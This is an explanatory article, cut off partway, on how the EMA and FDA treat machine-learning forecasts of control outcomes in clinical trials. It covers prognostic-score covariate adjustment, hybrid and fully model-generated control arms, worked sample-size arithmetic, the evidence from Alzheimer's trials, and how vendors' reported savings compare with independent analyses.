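# Regulatory acceptance of model-generated control arms in clinical trials

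## Control arms and the three ways a model can contribute to one

A control arm is the group of patients in a clinical trial who receive a placebo or the standard treatment, so that the trial can show what would have happened without the new drug. Recruiting control patients takes time, following them costs money, and many patients don't want to risk being assigned to the control arm. Over the past decade, several companies have built models that predict how a given patient would do on the control treatment, usually by using machine learning on the records of earlier patients. A trial can use these predictions to make the comparison between its arms more precise, to supplement a small control arm, or to replace the control arm entirely.

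Regulators, chiefly the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decide whether such a trial counts as evidence for approving a drug. Both have accepted forecasts as a statistical adjustment in an ordinary randomised trial, but neither has given similar general acceptance to model output that stands in for control patients. Companies are still interested in that second use. In October 2026 the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft announced plans to explore "synthetic or hybrid control arms", beginning with lung disease, according to Move the Needle's *Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft explore digital patient twins for drug trials* (2026).

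### What a control arm estimates

Statisticians describe each patient as having two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome on the drug, and Y(0), the outcome on the control treatment. Nobody can observe both in the same person, so a trial estimates the average difference across patients, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the expected value. Data from the treated patients give the average of Y(1), and data from the control arm give the average of Y(0).

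Suppose patients with a slowly worsening disease take a drug for a year and lose an average of 4 points on a clinical score. We can't tell much about the drug from this average alone, since the same patients might have lost 7 points without it, or 4, or only 2. Patients also respond to being in a trial, and those who enrolled during a bad spell tend to drift back towards their usual level. If a comparable control arm lost 7 points, the drug's estimated effect is 3 points.

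Randomisation makes the arms of a trial comparable. Chance alone decides who gets the drug, so a patient's age, severity of illness and genes don't affect which arm they join. *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) defines a confounder as a variable associated with both membership of the treated group and the outcome. Randomisation balances confounders across the arms on average, including unmeasured ones. This matters because an analyst can adjust for disease severity if somebody recorded it, but cannot adjust for a variable that nobody recorded.

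In a single-arm trial every patient gets the drug, and the control outcome has to come from somewhere else. The target becomes E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1], the average effect among the patients who were in fact treated (A = 1 marks the treated group). Bertolini and colleagues, who work at Unlearn.AI, a San Francisco company that sells such forecasts, list three conditions under which outside data can recover this quantity:

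- Consistency: the outcome on record is the one that belongs to the treatment the patient actually received, with no ambiguity about what the treatment was.
- Positivity: for every kind of patient in the trial, the outside data include some chance of finding a similar patient on the control treatment.
- Ignorability: once the analysis takes the measured variables into account, membership of the treated group carries no further information about a patient's potential outcomes.

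Randomisation guarantees ignorability by design, whereas a single-arm trial has to assume it, and the paper acknowledges that this may be the strongest of the assumptions. In discussions of outside controls, ignorability is usually called exchangeability, meaning that, given the measured variables, the outside controls would have had the same outcomes as the trial's own controls. A single-arm trial cannot confirm this from its own data because it has no control arm.

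### Bias, variance and the size of a trial

An estimated treatment effect can differ from the true effect because of variance or bias. Variance is the scatter in estimates caused by chance in which patients enroll and which arm they are assigned to. Repeating the trial with the same design would give a somewhat different estimate, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Bias is an error that pushes the estimate in the same direction every time. Enrolling more patients reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged.

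Because of this scatter, a trial can find an effect when there is none. The probability of this is the type I error rate, which designers conventionally hold at 5% two-sided, meaning 2.5% for a false finding of benefit and 2.5% for a false finding of harm. Power is the probability that the trial detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists, and designers commonly aim for 80% or 90%.

The example of the clinical score can now carry numbers. Let the outcome be continuous (a score rather than a yes-or-no event), with a standard deviation of 10 points among patients, and let the drug's true effect be 3 points. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, the standard formula for the number of patients per arm is

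n = 2 × 10² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 3² ≈ 175,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% test and the 80% power. The trial needs 350 patients in all. Its estimate of the effect will have a standard error of about 1.07 points, and it will declare a benefit if the estimate exceeds roughly 2.1.

If something makes the control outcomes look 1 point worse than they should, the bias is a little smaller than one standard error in a trial with 175 patients per arm. With 700 per arm, the standard error falls to 0.53 and the same bias is nearly two standard errors, so the larger trial would be more likely to report a benefit from a useless drug. This is why regulators treat the two kinds of error so differently. Unlearn met the FDA to get feedback on possible uses of its forecasts in trials. Its founder, Charles Fisher, recalls in *Success is never a straight line*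 (2022) that the agency confirmed that pivotal trials, on which approval rests, must control bias and the type I error rate even in the presence of "unknown unknowns".

### Covariate, supplement, replacement

A model's forecasts can enter the example trial in any of three roles, and the roles differ in how many real control patients remain.

In the covariate role, all the controls are real patients. Before treatment starts, the model uses each patient's baseline data, in both arms, to predict how that patient would fare on the control treatment. This prediction, called a prognostic score, goes into an analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), a linear regression of the outcome on treatment and on variables measured beforehand. If the score predicts well, it explains part of the 10-point scatter, and the trial needs fewer patients for the same power. The sponsor, the company running the trial, may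 choose to make the whole reduction in the control arm. The comparison still rests on randomisation, and the quality of the model affects only the comparison's precision. In slides for a webinar of the MRCT Center (2026), a clinical-trials policy centre linked to Harvard, Daniele Bertolini described the statistical risk as minimal, because a score with no predictive value uses up one degree of freedom, roughly the information in one patient out of 350.

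The supplement role produces a hybrid control arm. For example, a sponsor might randomise 175 patients to the drug and only 100 to control, then add 75 artificial patient records from a model and analyse them as if they were control patients. Statisticians call this borrowing, meaning that outside data count as evidence about the trial's own control outcome. The result depends partly on randomisation and partly on whether the 75 records are exchangeable with real control patients. If the records average 1 point too low and the analysis gives them the same weight as real patients, the control average falls by 75/175 of a point, or 0.43. Comparing the records with the 100 real controls is a weak check at this size. If both groups are equally variable, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 1-point error in the model would usually go unnoticed.

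In the replacement role, all the patients take the drug and the model supplies the entire comparison. If the model's average forecast is off by 1 point, the estimated effect is also off by 1 point, a third of the effect the trial was designed to detect. According to Bertolini's slides, bias here "translates directly into an incorrect efficacy conclusion". Developers can reduce the dependence on the model by combining its forecasts with records of real patients from outside the trial, but the result then also depends on how relevant those records are.

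| Role of the model's output | Real control patients in the example | Shift in the estimated effect if forecasts are 1 point too low for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 175, or fewer if the score predicts well | 0 |
| Supplement | 100 | 0.43 points |
| Replacement | 0 | 1 point |

The value in the top row is zero because the same error enters the regression in both arms, and adding a constant to every patient's score cannot favour one arm over the other.

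The same model can fill any of these roles, but the choice of role affects the risk of bias, as Unlearn's history shows. According to Fisher, the company began thinking in 2018 about using its forecasts as individual controls in single-arm trials. It gave up the idea because trials without randomised controls are prone to bias from unknown confounders, and turned to the prognostic score instead. Its scientists have since returned to single-arm trials. In a 2026 paper, Bertolini and colleagues at the company again propose the replacement role, with statistical corrections that they argue make the estimates more robust. They acknowledge that the evidence from such trials does not match that from randomised ones, and they propose the approach mainly for early development and for settings where randomisation is infeasible.

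### Digital twins and two kinds of "synthetic" control

The field's vocabulary does not separate these roles clearly. Vendors use "digital twin" to mean a model's forecast of one patient's course under the control treatment, however the trial uses that forecast. The MRCT Center's definition ties each twin to a specific trial participant, whereas synthetic data are artificial records that reproduce the statistical properties of a real dataset without matching any individual. A twin may be a single number or a set of simulated courses for the patient. The average of those courses is a prognostic score.

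An external control arm consists of real patients from outside the trial, drawn from sources such as earlier trials, disease registries or hospital records. A generated control arm consists of artificial patient records that a model produces and the analysis treats as control patients, so no one experienced the outcomes they record. Chao-Yi Wu of Massachusetts General Hospital, another speaker in the MRCT Center's webinar, built both kinds of comparator for a completed trial of video conversations among 186 socially isolated people aged 75 and over. The choice of comparator affected the results, but the matched real patients and the simulated ones still identified largely the same people as responding to the treatment, with an agreement of 0.92 on one cognitive test and 0.87 on another.

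"Synthetic control arm" can mean a comparator generated by a model or one assembled from real patients outside the trial. Pasculli, Virgolin and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development*, reviewed 91 papers and found that some authors reserve "synthetic" for the output of generative models. Others apply it to real patients from registries or earlier trials, reasoning that these patients are not part of the original trial sample. Medidata's *Synthetic Control Arm in Clinical Trials* uses the phrase as a registered trademark for a comparator that the company assembles from real patients' data. The drug company Servier uses both meanings on a single web page. It first describes synthetic arms as data from external sources, then later distinguishes them from external control arms as data that statistical models generate. Bertolini and colleagues use "synthetic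 controls" for any patient-level comparator built to reflect the people enrolled, whether it comes from outside patients or from a model.

Pasculli and colleagues also point out that the FDA's 2023 draft guidance on external controls defines them as a group of people and does not address whether artificial records could make up such a group. The similar term "virtual control groups" adds to the confusion. In March 2026 the EMA (2026) published a draft opinion in favour of these groups, which would replace the control animals in certain dose-finding studies in rats with comparators selected from existing control data. The opinion does not cover control arms in human trials.

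The confusion can mislead readers about what regulators have accepted. In its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), the EMA accepted Unlearn's procedure for including a prognostic score in the ANCOVA of a randomised controlled trial with a continuous outcome. Every control patient in such a trial is a real person. Colin Hill's *Virtual Patients, Real Results*, an article in a drug-industry magazine, describes this as a favourable opinion on "the application of digital twins" in mid-stage and late-stage trials. Hill writes as a representative of Aitia, a company that builds digital twins. His article opens with the cruelty of giving placebo to a patient in need and looks forward to replacing placebo groups with "virtual representations of humans", so a reader would naturally conclude that the EMA has approved virtual placebo patients.

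Hill's wording is not exactly false, since a prognostic score can come from a digital twin, but it leaves out how the score is used, which is what the agency judged. The press release in which Unlearn announced the opinion invites a similar misreading when it mentions control arms up to 35% smaller. The arms are smaller because a less noisy comparison needs fewer patients, not because twins replace the missing patients. *Causal inference and digital twins*, a journal article, also blurs the distinction by citing the PROCOVA opinion in a section with "digital-twin-based control arms" in its heading, although it does call the method "digital twin–adjacent". Drug Target Review's *The AI model that is changing clinical trial design*, an article about Unlearn's models, is more careful. It describes twins as simulated control groups for exploration and planning, and adds that regulators do not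 yet accept them for decisions.

### How a regulator accepts a method

"Accepted" can itself mean several things, because a method can reach the EMA or the FDA by four routes.

The most general form of regulatory acceptance is guidance, a published document in which an agency sets out what it expects of a type of evidence. Examples include the FDA's 2023 draft on external controls and its later draft on artificial intelligence in drug development. Guidance does not certify any particular model.

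A company can also ask regulators for advice on one trial. At the EMA, a sponsor that wants to use a forecasting model in a single drug's development would ask for product-specific scientific advice. The FDA discusses trial designs with sponsors in formal meetings. It also holds Critical Path Innovation Meetings on methods that aren't tied to a single drug, and Fisher heard about the unknown unknowns in one of these.

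Qualification is a judgement on a method, separate from any one drug. The EMA finds the method acceptable for a stated context of use, meaning the method's specific role and scope in answering a stated question. According to the EMA's *Qualification of novel methodologies (QoNM) for medicinal product development* (2026), the method must be applicable across developers and drugs, and a proprietary method is eligible if other companies will be able to obtain it. A developer with limited evidence so far can request qualification advice, which the EMA gives in a confidential letter. The EMA may also propose a public letter of support for a promising method that is not ready for qualification. For a full qualification opinion, the EMA publishes a draft with its assessment of the evidence and invites comments, and its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) then makes the final decision.

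The FDA similarly defines qualification as a conclusion that a drug development tool can be relied upon within its stated context of use. Any developer may then generally include the tool in an application without the agency reconsidering its suitability. Tools that did not fit the existing programmes had no obvious route to qualification until November 2020, when the FDA launched ISTAND, a programme it has since made permanent.

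The remaining route is the review of a drug's marketing application, where assessors consider the method as part of the evidence for that drug. The EMA's procedural guidance states that qualification is not a precondition. Assessors can accept a method if the data show it is fit for purpose in that development programme and for a defined context of use. The next developer to use the method has no qualification opinion to cite and must make the case again with its own data.

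## Predicted outcomes as a covariate: why a poor model does not bias the result

The EMA accepted Unlearn's procedure without endorsing any particular forecasting model. It could do so because a poor forecast makes a randomised trial less precise but does not bias its result. The absence of bias depends on assumptions, some of which can fail in a real trial. Good forecasts can add precision, but the evidence supports smaller gains than advertised.

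### The regression

To use a prognostic score in the example trial of 350 patients, the analyst fits the ANCOVA

Y = a + τW + bM + error.

Here Y is a patient's outcome, W is 1 for a patient on the drug and 0 for a control, and M = m(X) is the prognostic score that a model m computes from the patient's baseline data X. The coefficient τ is the treatment effect, and b is the slope that relates outcomes to forecasts within the arms. Least squares gives the estimate

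τ̂ = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − b̂(M̄₁ − M̄₀),

where a bar marks an average over the treated arm (1) or the control arm (0), and a hat marks an estimate. The term Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀ is the plain difference in average outcomes. The term b̂(M̄₁ − M̄₀) corrects it for any difference between the arms in average forecast. If the treated patients happened to have forecasts 1 point worse than the controls, and the slope is 0.8, the regression adds 0.8 points to the drug's estimated benefit.

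Because of randomisation, a quantity that depends only on X can differ between the arms only by chance, so the expected value of M̄₁ − M̄₀ is zero. This holds for any function m, even one that does not predict the outcome at all. As the trial grows, b̂ approaches a fixed value, so the correction averages zero and the estimate stays centred on the true effect.

The argument is exact only for large trials, so statisticians call this estimate asymptotically unbiased. The slope b̂ is calculated from the same patients as the averages, so its error can be related to the chance difference between the arms. The EMA's opinion describes the resulting bias as typically negligible.

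The slope also limits the damage from a badly calibrated model, because the trial's own outcomes determine the slope's value. If the forecasts are twice as spread out as they should be, the slope halves. If they are unrelated to the outcome, the slope falls close to zero and the estimate is close to the unadjusted difference between arms.

Trials adjusted for prognostic scores long before machine learning. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020) set out the theory for Unlearn in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*. They point out that trials often adjust for the Framingham risk score, a standard predictor of heart disease that is the output of a simple prognostic model.

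### The 1 − R² rule

For a given slope b, the analysis compares the arms' averages of Y − bM instead of Y. Across patients, this quantity has the variance

σ² − 2bRσs + b²s²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, s is the standard deviation of the score, and R is the correlation between them, which for now is the same in both arms. The variance is smallest at b = Rσ/s, where it equals σ²(1 − R²). Least squares finds this slope, apart from sampling error. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the variance, so the score reduces both by the fraction R².

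With R = 0.5, the example trial needs about 262 patients instead of 350. If the sponsor kept all 350, the standard error would fall from 1.07 to 0.93 points and the power would rise from 80% to 90%.

If the sponsor keeps 175 patients on the drug and reduces only the control arm, that arm shrinks by the fraction 2R²/(1 + R²). For R = 0.5 this is 40%, from 175 patients to 105. That is a larger percentage than the 25% reduction with equal arms, but the trial needs more patients in total, 280, because unequal arms use patients less efficiently.

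R is often lower in the treated arm because the model learned from patients on the control treatment. If outcomes are equally variable in both arms, the rule still works with the average of the two correlations. *Prediction-powered Inference for Clinical Trials*, a paper that re-analysed an Alzheimer's trial, gives an extreme example. On a common cognitive test, the forecasts correlated 0.625 with the outcome among controls but only 0.125 among treated patients. The control correlation alone would imply a saving of 39%. The average correlation of 0.375 implies 14%, close to the R² of 15% that the paper reports for the whole trial.

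Schuler and colleagues show that the same rule gives an upper limit on the variance, even if the linear model does not describe the data correctly. They also prove two theorems about when no better analysis exists.

- Theorem 1 assumes that the drug's effect is constant, so that patients with any baseline data X gain the same amount τ on average. If the score equals the true expected control outcome, E[Y(0) | X], the ANCOVA has the lowest asymptotic variance of any regular and asymptotically linear estimator that uses X. The technical phrase covers practically every estimator in use for trials with continuous outcomes.
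- Theorem 2 reaches the same conclusion for a score that a model learns from historical data. It again assumes a constant effect, and requires that the baseline data, the expected control outcomes and the model's predictions all stay within bounds. The model's error must shrink to zero as the historical dataset grows, and the trial must not grow faster than that dataset.

The theorems concern precision only. When their assumptions fail, the estimate stays unbiased but some other analysis may be more precise.

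The same paper also proves that adding a score never increases the asymptotic variance if the regression includes interaction terms, which let the slope differ between the arms. Without those terms, a score can reduce precision if the drug's effect varies between patients and the arms are unequal in size. The EMA tells sponsors in its guideline on covariates to leave interactions out of the primary analysis, and Unlearn did so in its submission to the agency. A sponsor that follows this guidance and removes patients only from the control arm therefore has no guarantee that the score won't reduce precision. Schuler and colleagues expect such losses to be rare.

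### What can break the guarantee

The most important premise is that nobody used the trial's results to build or choose the score. A flexible model trained on the trial's own outcomes will also fit some of their noise. The remaining scatter then looks smaller than it is, which makes the confidence interval too narrow and produces too many false positives. The score's inputs must also date from before treatment. If the score includes a blood test from week four and the drug changes the result of that test, M̄₁ − M̄₀ no longer averages zero, and the regression removes part of the drug's effect along with the noise.

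An analyst can build a valid score from the trial's own patients, but this requires a different method and theory. *"Within-trial" prognostic score adjustment is targeted maximum likelihood estimation* (2025) argues that this is a form of targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which fits flexible models to the trial data and then corrects them for the error this introduces. For scores from models trained on historical data, Ross, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2024) describe Unlearn's proposed safeguards in *Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins*. The sponsor records the locked model, including its weights, in the trial's protocol or analysis plan. The developers receive baseline data, return scores, and learn who received the drug only after delivering the final scores.

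Unlearn's original procedure produced too many false positives in small trials because it compared the estimate with a normal curve, which ignores the uncertainty in the estimated scatter. In a trial of 20 patients with one covariate, a nominal 5% test of this kind has an actual false-positive rate of nearly 7%. The EMA recommended the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the scatter, and Unlearn agreed that this was reasonable for smaller trials.

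A score that fits controls better than treated patients leaves less unexplained variation in the control arm, but the ordinary standard error assumes the same amount in both arms. When the arms also differ in size, the type I error rate rises if the smaller arm has more unexplained variation and falls if it has less. Robust ("sandwich") standard errors avoid this assumption by estimating the variation from each patient's own residual. They are unreliable in small samples, so the EMA asked for a version with a bias correction.

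Complex models can also produce a few extreme scores from ordinary-looking inputs, and one patient with an extreme score can change the slope substantially. The EMA recommends checking whether any single patient has a large effect on the result. Missing inputs mostly reduce precision. The model can still produce a score once the gaps are filled, but that score correlates less with the outcome. The EMA wants the sponsor to specify in advance how it will fill the gaps, and to use no data from after the start of treatment to do so.

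Precision also falls when the trial's patients differ from those in the historical data. The model fixes the relative weight of every input in advance, and the trial analysis can only rescale the overall prediction. An ordinary ANCOVA estimates a separate coefficient for each covariate from the trial itself. The EMA notes that the ordinary analysis may do better in some trials, even when the model has the right form, because the model's fixed coefficients can be wrong for the new population.

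All of this applies to continuous outcomes, where the target is a difference in averages. For yes-or-no outcomes and survival times, trials often use logistic or Cox regression, where the choice of covariates changes what is being estimated, even in a perfectly randomised trial. The estimate becomes the effect among patients with the same covariate values. In *Covariate Adjustment* (2023), a presentation of personal views, Brandt, a statistician at Germany's drug regulator, concluded that a model-generated score "appears currently not recommendable" in such regressions. Readers would have to know what the score means to interpret the effect, and with a machine-learning score they usually don't.

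### Simulations

In its submission, which the EMA published with its opinion, Unlearn tested the method on simulated trials in which the true effect was known. Each run generated historical controls, trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on them, and then simulated a trial of 500 patients with equal arms. The company repeated this 10,000 times in each of four scenarios and recorded the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true effect.

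| Scenario | No adjustment | Score only | Ordinary covariates only | Covariates and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome depends linearly on the covariates | 3.49 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Non-linear dependence | 7.73 | 1.85 | 5.11 | 1.82 |
| Effect varies between patients | 5.54 | 2.32 | 2.98 | 2.19 |
| Historical patients differ from trial patients | 7.65 | 6.79 | 5.00 | 4.86 |

Adjusting for the score reduced the error in every scenario compared with no adjustment. In the linear scenario, adjusting for ordinary covariates alone did better than adjusting for the score alone, and adding the score to the covariates did not help. When the historical patients differed from the trial patients, covariates alone again did better than the score alone, and adding the score lowered the error only from 5.00 to 4.86. The score made a large difference where the outcome depended on the covariates in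 a nonlinear way that a linear regression cannot capture.

The simulated patients were also far more predictable than real ones. An analysis with a perfect score had an error of 0.82 in the linear scenario, so the covariates explained about three quarters of the variation in outcomes. In the non-linear scenario they explained nearly nine tenths. The simulations are good evidence that the method behaves as the theory predicts, but they don't show how much a sponsor will save by using it.

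### The DHA trial

The submission's evidence from real patients came from a completed trial of docosahexaenoic acid (DHA), an omega-3 fatty acid, in mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. The trial randomised 238 patients to DHA and 164 to placebo and followed them for 18 months. Unlearn trained two models, a random forest and a deep-learning model, on 6,919 patients from observational studies and the control arms of earlier trials. In historical patients outside the training data, the correlation between forecast and actual change in ADAS-Cog11, a scale of cognitive ability, was 0.36 for the random forest and 0.43 for the deep-learning model.

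The 95% confidence interval was ±2.03 points without adjustment, ±1.96 with adjustment for the random-forest score, and ±1.88 with adjustment for the deep-learning score. The two scores therefore reduced variance by about 7% and 14%, compared with the 13% and 18% expected from the historical correlations. DHA showed no benefit in any of the analyses, as in the original report.

Unlearn then reduced both correlations by a tenth, in case they were optimistic, and recalculated how many patients the trial would have needed. The total fell from 402 to 361 with the random forest and to 343 with the deep-learning model, reductions of 10% and 15%. The interval for ADAS-Cog11 stayed about as wide as before. The interval for a second outcome, the Clinical Dementia Rating, became up to 6% wider because the company had chosen the sample size for ADAS-Cog11 alone.

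The EMA objected that Unlearn had excluded patients who dropped out, and said it would not accept this in a regulatory analysis. Patients drop out after randomisation, and the drug can be the cause. If side effects lead frailer patients to leave the treated arm, the remaining patients in the two arms are no longer comparable, and adjusting for a prognostic score may not correct the difference. The exclusion was large, since the company's calculation assumed that 30% of patients would drop out. The historical correlations also came from patients with measurements through 18 months, so they describe people who stayed.

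Ross and colleagues extended the method to trials that measure the outcome at several visits by combining the score with a mixed model for repeated measures (MMRM), a standard regression that uses every visit of every patient. A patient who leaves after six months therefore still contributes six months of data. Each visit has its own intercept, treatment effect and slopes on the forecasts for the different visits. The model also estimates how a patient's results at different visits vary together. The reported result is the treatment effect at the last visit. This estimate stays unbiased if the recorded data account for who left, but it can be biased if patients left for reasons that nobody measured.

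The repeated-measures version has no closed formula for the sample size, so a planner can run simulations or use the single-visit formula as a conservative estimate. Ross and colleagues re-analysed trials in Alzheimer's disease and in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, and found that fewer patients could have given the same results or better. In both cases, they compared against a mixed model with no covariates.

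### Gains over ordinary covariates

The choice of comparison matters because most trials already record age, disease severity and the baseline value of the outcome, and could adjust for those instead of a machine-learning score. In Schuler and colleagues' historical data for the DHA project, the random forest's predictions correlated 0.44 with the outcome, while the best single baseline measurement, part of the cognitive test itself, correlated 0.39. By the 1 − R² rule, adjusting for that measurement alone would reduce the example trial from 350 patients to 297, and adjusting for the random forest's predictions would reduce it to 282.

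Schuler and colleagues also re-analysed the DHA trial with 37 ordinary covariates in the regression. The confidence interval for ADAS-Cog11 narrowed from ±2.02 points to ±1.72, which means the variance fell by more than a quarter. Adding the score narrowed the interval to ±1.69. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the covariates. With interactions, the regression had to estimate 76 coefficients from at most about 400 patients, and sandwich standard errors tend to be too small in that situation. Schuler and colleagues note that analysts rarely if ever adjust for so many variables, and that a single score lets them use the same information with one coefficient. Even so, the score added little to what the other variables already provided.

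*How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (Shao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark from outside the industry, based on a re-analysis of 50 completed trials with 29,094 participants and 574 treatment comparisons. Adjusting for ordinary covariates reduced the variance by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. Machine-learning estimators, including TMLE, were no more precise than plain ANCOVA and did worse in small trials. Those estimators learned from each trial's own patients, so the study did not test models trained on thousands of historical patients. The results do suggest that linear regression is often enough to capture the relationship between baseline data and outcome.

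The best-documented later test of a historical score is AWARE, a phase 2 trial of the antibody tilavonemab in 453 patients with early Alzheimer's disease. *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025), a joint analysis by the drug's developer AbbVie and Unlearn, compared the forecasts with outcomes at 96 weeks. The correlations were 0.360 for the Clinical Dementia Rating and 0.305 for a version of ADAS-Cog. Adjusting for the score cut the unexplained variance by about 11% compared with an unadjusted model, and Wang and colleagues estimated that it could reduce the number of patients needed by 5–10%. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) describes a fuller analysis of the same trial, with variance reductions of 9–15% across selected cognitive outcomes. A correlation of 0.36 implies a reduction of 13%, the same as Shao and colleagues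 found for ordinary covariates in the median trial.

Unlearn's promotional figures for its work with AbbVie are higher, and they vary.

| Source | Smaller trial | Smaller control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, conference abstract | 5–10% | not given |
| Unlearn, company news | 13% | 23% |
| Unlearn, interview with NeurologyLive | up to 15% | up to 26% |
| Unlearn's *The scientific intelligence layer for clinical development* | 17% | 25% |

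Differences in the outcome, the version of the model and the margin for optimism could all produce this spread. Each pair of figures in the two columns probably describes one gain in two forms, so a sponsor would not get both reductions together. For two equal arms, the formula 2R²/(1 + R²) converts a 13% reduction in all patients to a 23% reduction in controls, and a 15% reduction to 26%. These are the pairs that the company reports. AWARE had three dose groups and one placebo group of equal size, so removing 23% of the placebo group would have made the whole trial about 6% smaller.

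In the interview, Unlearn cited control arms up to 33% smaller in a re-analysis of three phase 3 Alzheimer's trials with Johnson & Johnson, and the company's news reports 38% for Parkinson's disease. For equal arms, the same conversion gives required correlations of about 0.45 and 0.48. Both are plausible and well below the 0.8 that Unlearn called realistic with current technology in its submission to the EMA. Vendor figures can also come from synthetic data. Kusiak, Mak‐McCully and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging digital twins for sample size reduction, powering secondary endpoints or subgroups*, used a synthetic dataset they had built to resemble the patients of a large trial of the Alzheimer's drug donanemab.

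The gain may not depend on generative AI. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* notes that an independent method without a generative model, which predicts a patient's course from the most similar earlier patients, achieved savings comparable to the sponsors' 9–15%. The review concludes that the benefit comes from having a prognostic variable, however one obtains it.

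### When a score is worth building

Three academic statisticians, Siegfried, Senn and Hothorn, express the saving as the product of two factors in *On the relevance of prognostic information for clinical trials* (2021). One is the share of the variation in outcomes that a perfect score would explain. The other is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the sponsor's score and the perfect one. If a perfect score would explain half of the variation and ρ is 0.8, the saving is 0.5 × 0.8² = 32%. Small historical datasets lower ρ, and so do changes in the disease or its treatment since the data were collected.

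By their rule of thumb, a saving above 20% requires a perfect score to explain more than 30% of the variation and ρ to exceed about 0.8. If ρ is only 0.6, a perfect score has to explain more than half of the variation. They suggest that a saving below 10% may not be worth the effort, which would exclude much of the range that Wang and colleagues estimated for AWARE. Some diseases are more predictable. Siegfried and colleagues cite a model for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that explained up to 36% of the variation in how fast patients climb four stairs.

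Siegfried and colleagues also calculated how much precision is lost by adjusting for several covariates directly instead of for a single score. Chance differences between the arms make the treatment effect harder to separate from the covariates, which inflates the expected variance by a factor of (n − 3)/(n − 3 − k) for n patients and k covariates. In the example trial, five covariates inflate the variance by 1.5% and a single score by 0.3%, a trivial difference. In a trial of 60 patients, ten covariates inflate it by 21% and a single score by less than 2%. They therefore recommend plain ANCOVA for a large trial with a few known prognostic variables, and see a role for the score when the trial is small, there are many candidate variables and the historical dataset is large.

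Rare diseases usually meet the first of these conditions but not the last. Still, *How to improve statistical power in a trial with SCA2 patients* reports narrower confidence intervals in a trial of spinocerebellar ataxia type 2, a rare inherited movement disorder, after adjusting for predictions of the disease's natural course. In *Acceptability of prognostic score covariate adjustment and Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation (TMLE)* (2025), Ratitch and Farjat, two statisticians at Bayer, describe a score as also useful in trials where nobody knows in advance which variables are prognostic. TMLE can be used in those trials too and needs no historical data, but it is harder to implement and cannot draw on large historical datasets as a score can.

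European guidance asks for a few covariates with a clear clinical justification and a simple form. Brandt is concerned that a machine-learning score combines many variables into one number that a clinician may be unable to interpret. The score can also overlap with covariates already in the model, and it complicates subgroup analysis. Brandt asks whether trials would be giving up clinical interpretability in exchange for small p-values.

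The presentation illustrates this worry with a sponsor that runs a single pivotal trial and adjusts for its own black-box score, which nobody else has validated or used. The drug shows a clinically relevant benefit with p = 0.01 when the analysis includes the score, and a borderline benefit with p = 0.08 when it does not. The sponsor argues that it alone bears any risk, because a bad score reduces power but does not inflate the type I error rate.

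The sponsor's statistics are right, but greater precision alone is unlikely to explain the fall in the p-value from 0.08 to 0.01. Those values put the estimate 1.75 and 2.58 standard errors from zero. For a smaller standard error alone to produce that change, the score would need a correlation of about 0.73 with the outcome, twice the best figure from AWARE. With a correlation of 0.4, p would fall only to about 0.06. The rest of the fall must come from the correction term b̂(M̄₁ − M̄₀), which means that the treated patients happened to have worse forecasts than the controls.

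Correcting for such an imbalance is legitimate, and across many trials it helps and hurts sponsors equally. Shao and colleagues found that the shifts in their 574 comparisons were roughly symmetric around zero. But a sponsor that tried several scores and kept the one with the most favourable imbalance could report the same pair of p-values as a sponsor that chose its score in advance. A regulator cannot tell the two apart from the trial's results, so it needs proof that the score was locked beforehand. Some developers have proposed keeping their models confidential and handing over only the scores. Brandt objects that everyone involved needs to understand the model, and that it should be open to the public.

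## What the EMA qualified in 2022 and how the FDA replied

According to Fisher, Unlearn applied to the EMA in April 2021. The agency published its final opinion in September 2022, after two lists of issues, a discussion meeting and a public consultation. It had few concerns about the regression itself and mostly asked how a sponsor should plan a trial around a score whose accuracy can only be estimated, and how the score should be used alongside the other variables in the analysis.

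### The committee's answers on the three steps

PROCOVA has three steps. A developer trains a model on past control patients and measures how well its score predicts their outcomes. The trial's statistician then uses the expected correlation R between score and outcome to calculate how many patients to enrol. After the trial, the statistician fits an ANCOVA with the score as a covariate. The EMA's committee, the CHMP, gave a different answer on each step.

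The EMA accepted prognostic score adjustment as a primary analysis for randomised phase 2 and phase 3 trials with continuous outcomes, reasoning that it is a special case of ANCOVA and that a poor model cannot bias it. The committee saw it as a formal version of adjustments trials already made, such as those for imaging-based risk scores in oncology. The opinion does not cover regressions for other kinds of outcome. The committee added that it did not mean to single out PROCOVA as "the" method, so a sponsor may choose another acceptable one.

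The committee declined to qualify any procedure for building the model. Unlearn had explored only a few settings but had asked for a context of use that covered every disease with a continuous outcome and historical data. The committee could not foresee whether a model would work in each of these diseases, because some outcomes may be unpredictable and a change in standard treatment can make past control patients a poor guide to new ones. It therefore would not vouch for the precision of prognostic models in general or say whether they would meaningfully reduce the number of patients a trial needs. It still called model building a necessary part of the method, so every sponsor has to build a model and defend it.

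The committee agreed that a sponsor planning a trial may in principle enrol fewer patients because of the score, if the sample size calculation allows for uncertainty in its assumptions and the trial stays large enough for its other purposes.

### Discounting the correlation

Under the 1 − R² rule, the reduction in sample size depends on the value of R in the coming trial, which the sponsor can only estimate from earlier patients. That estimate can be too high if the model fitted noise, the new patients differ, or the score predicts less well in the treated arm.

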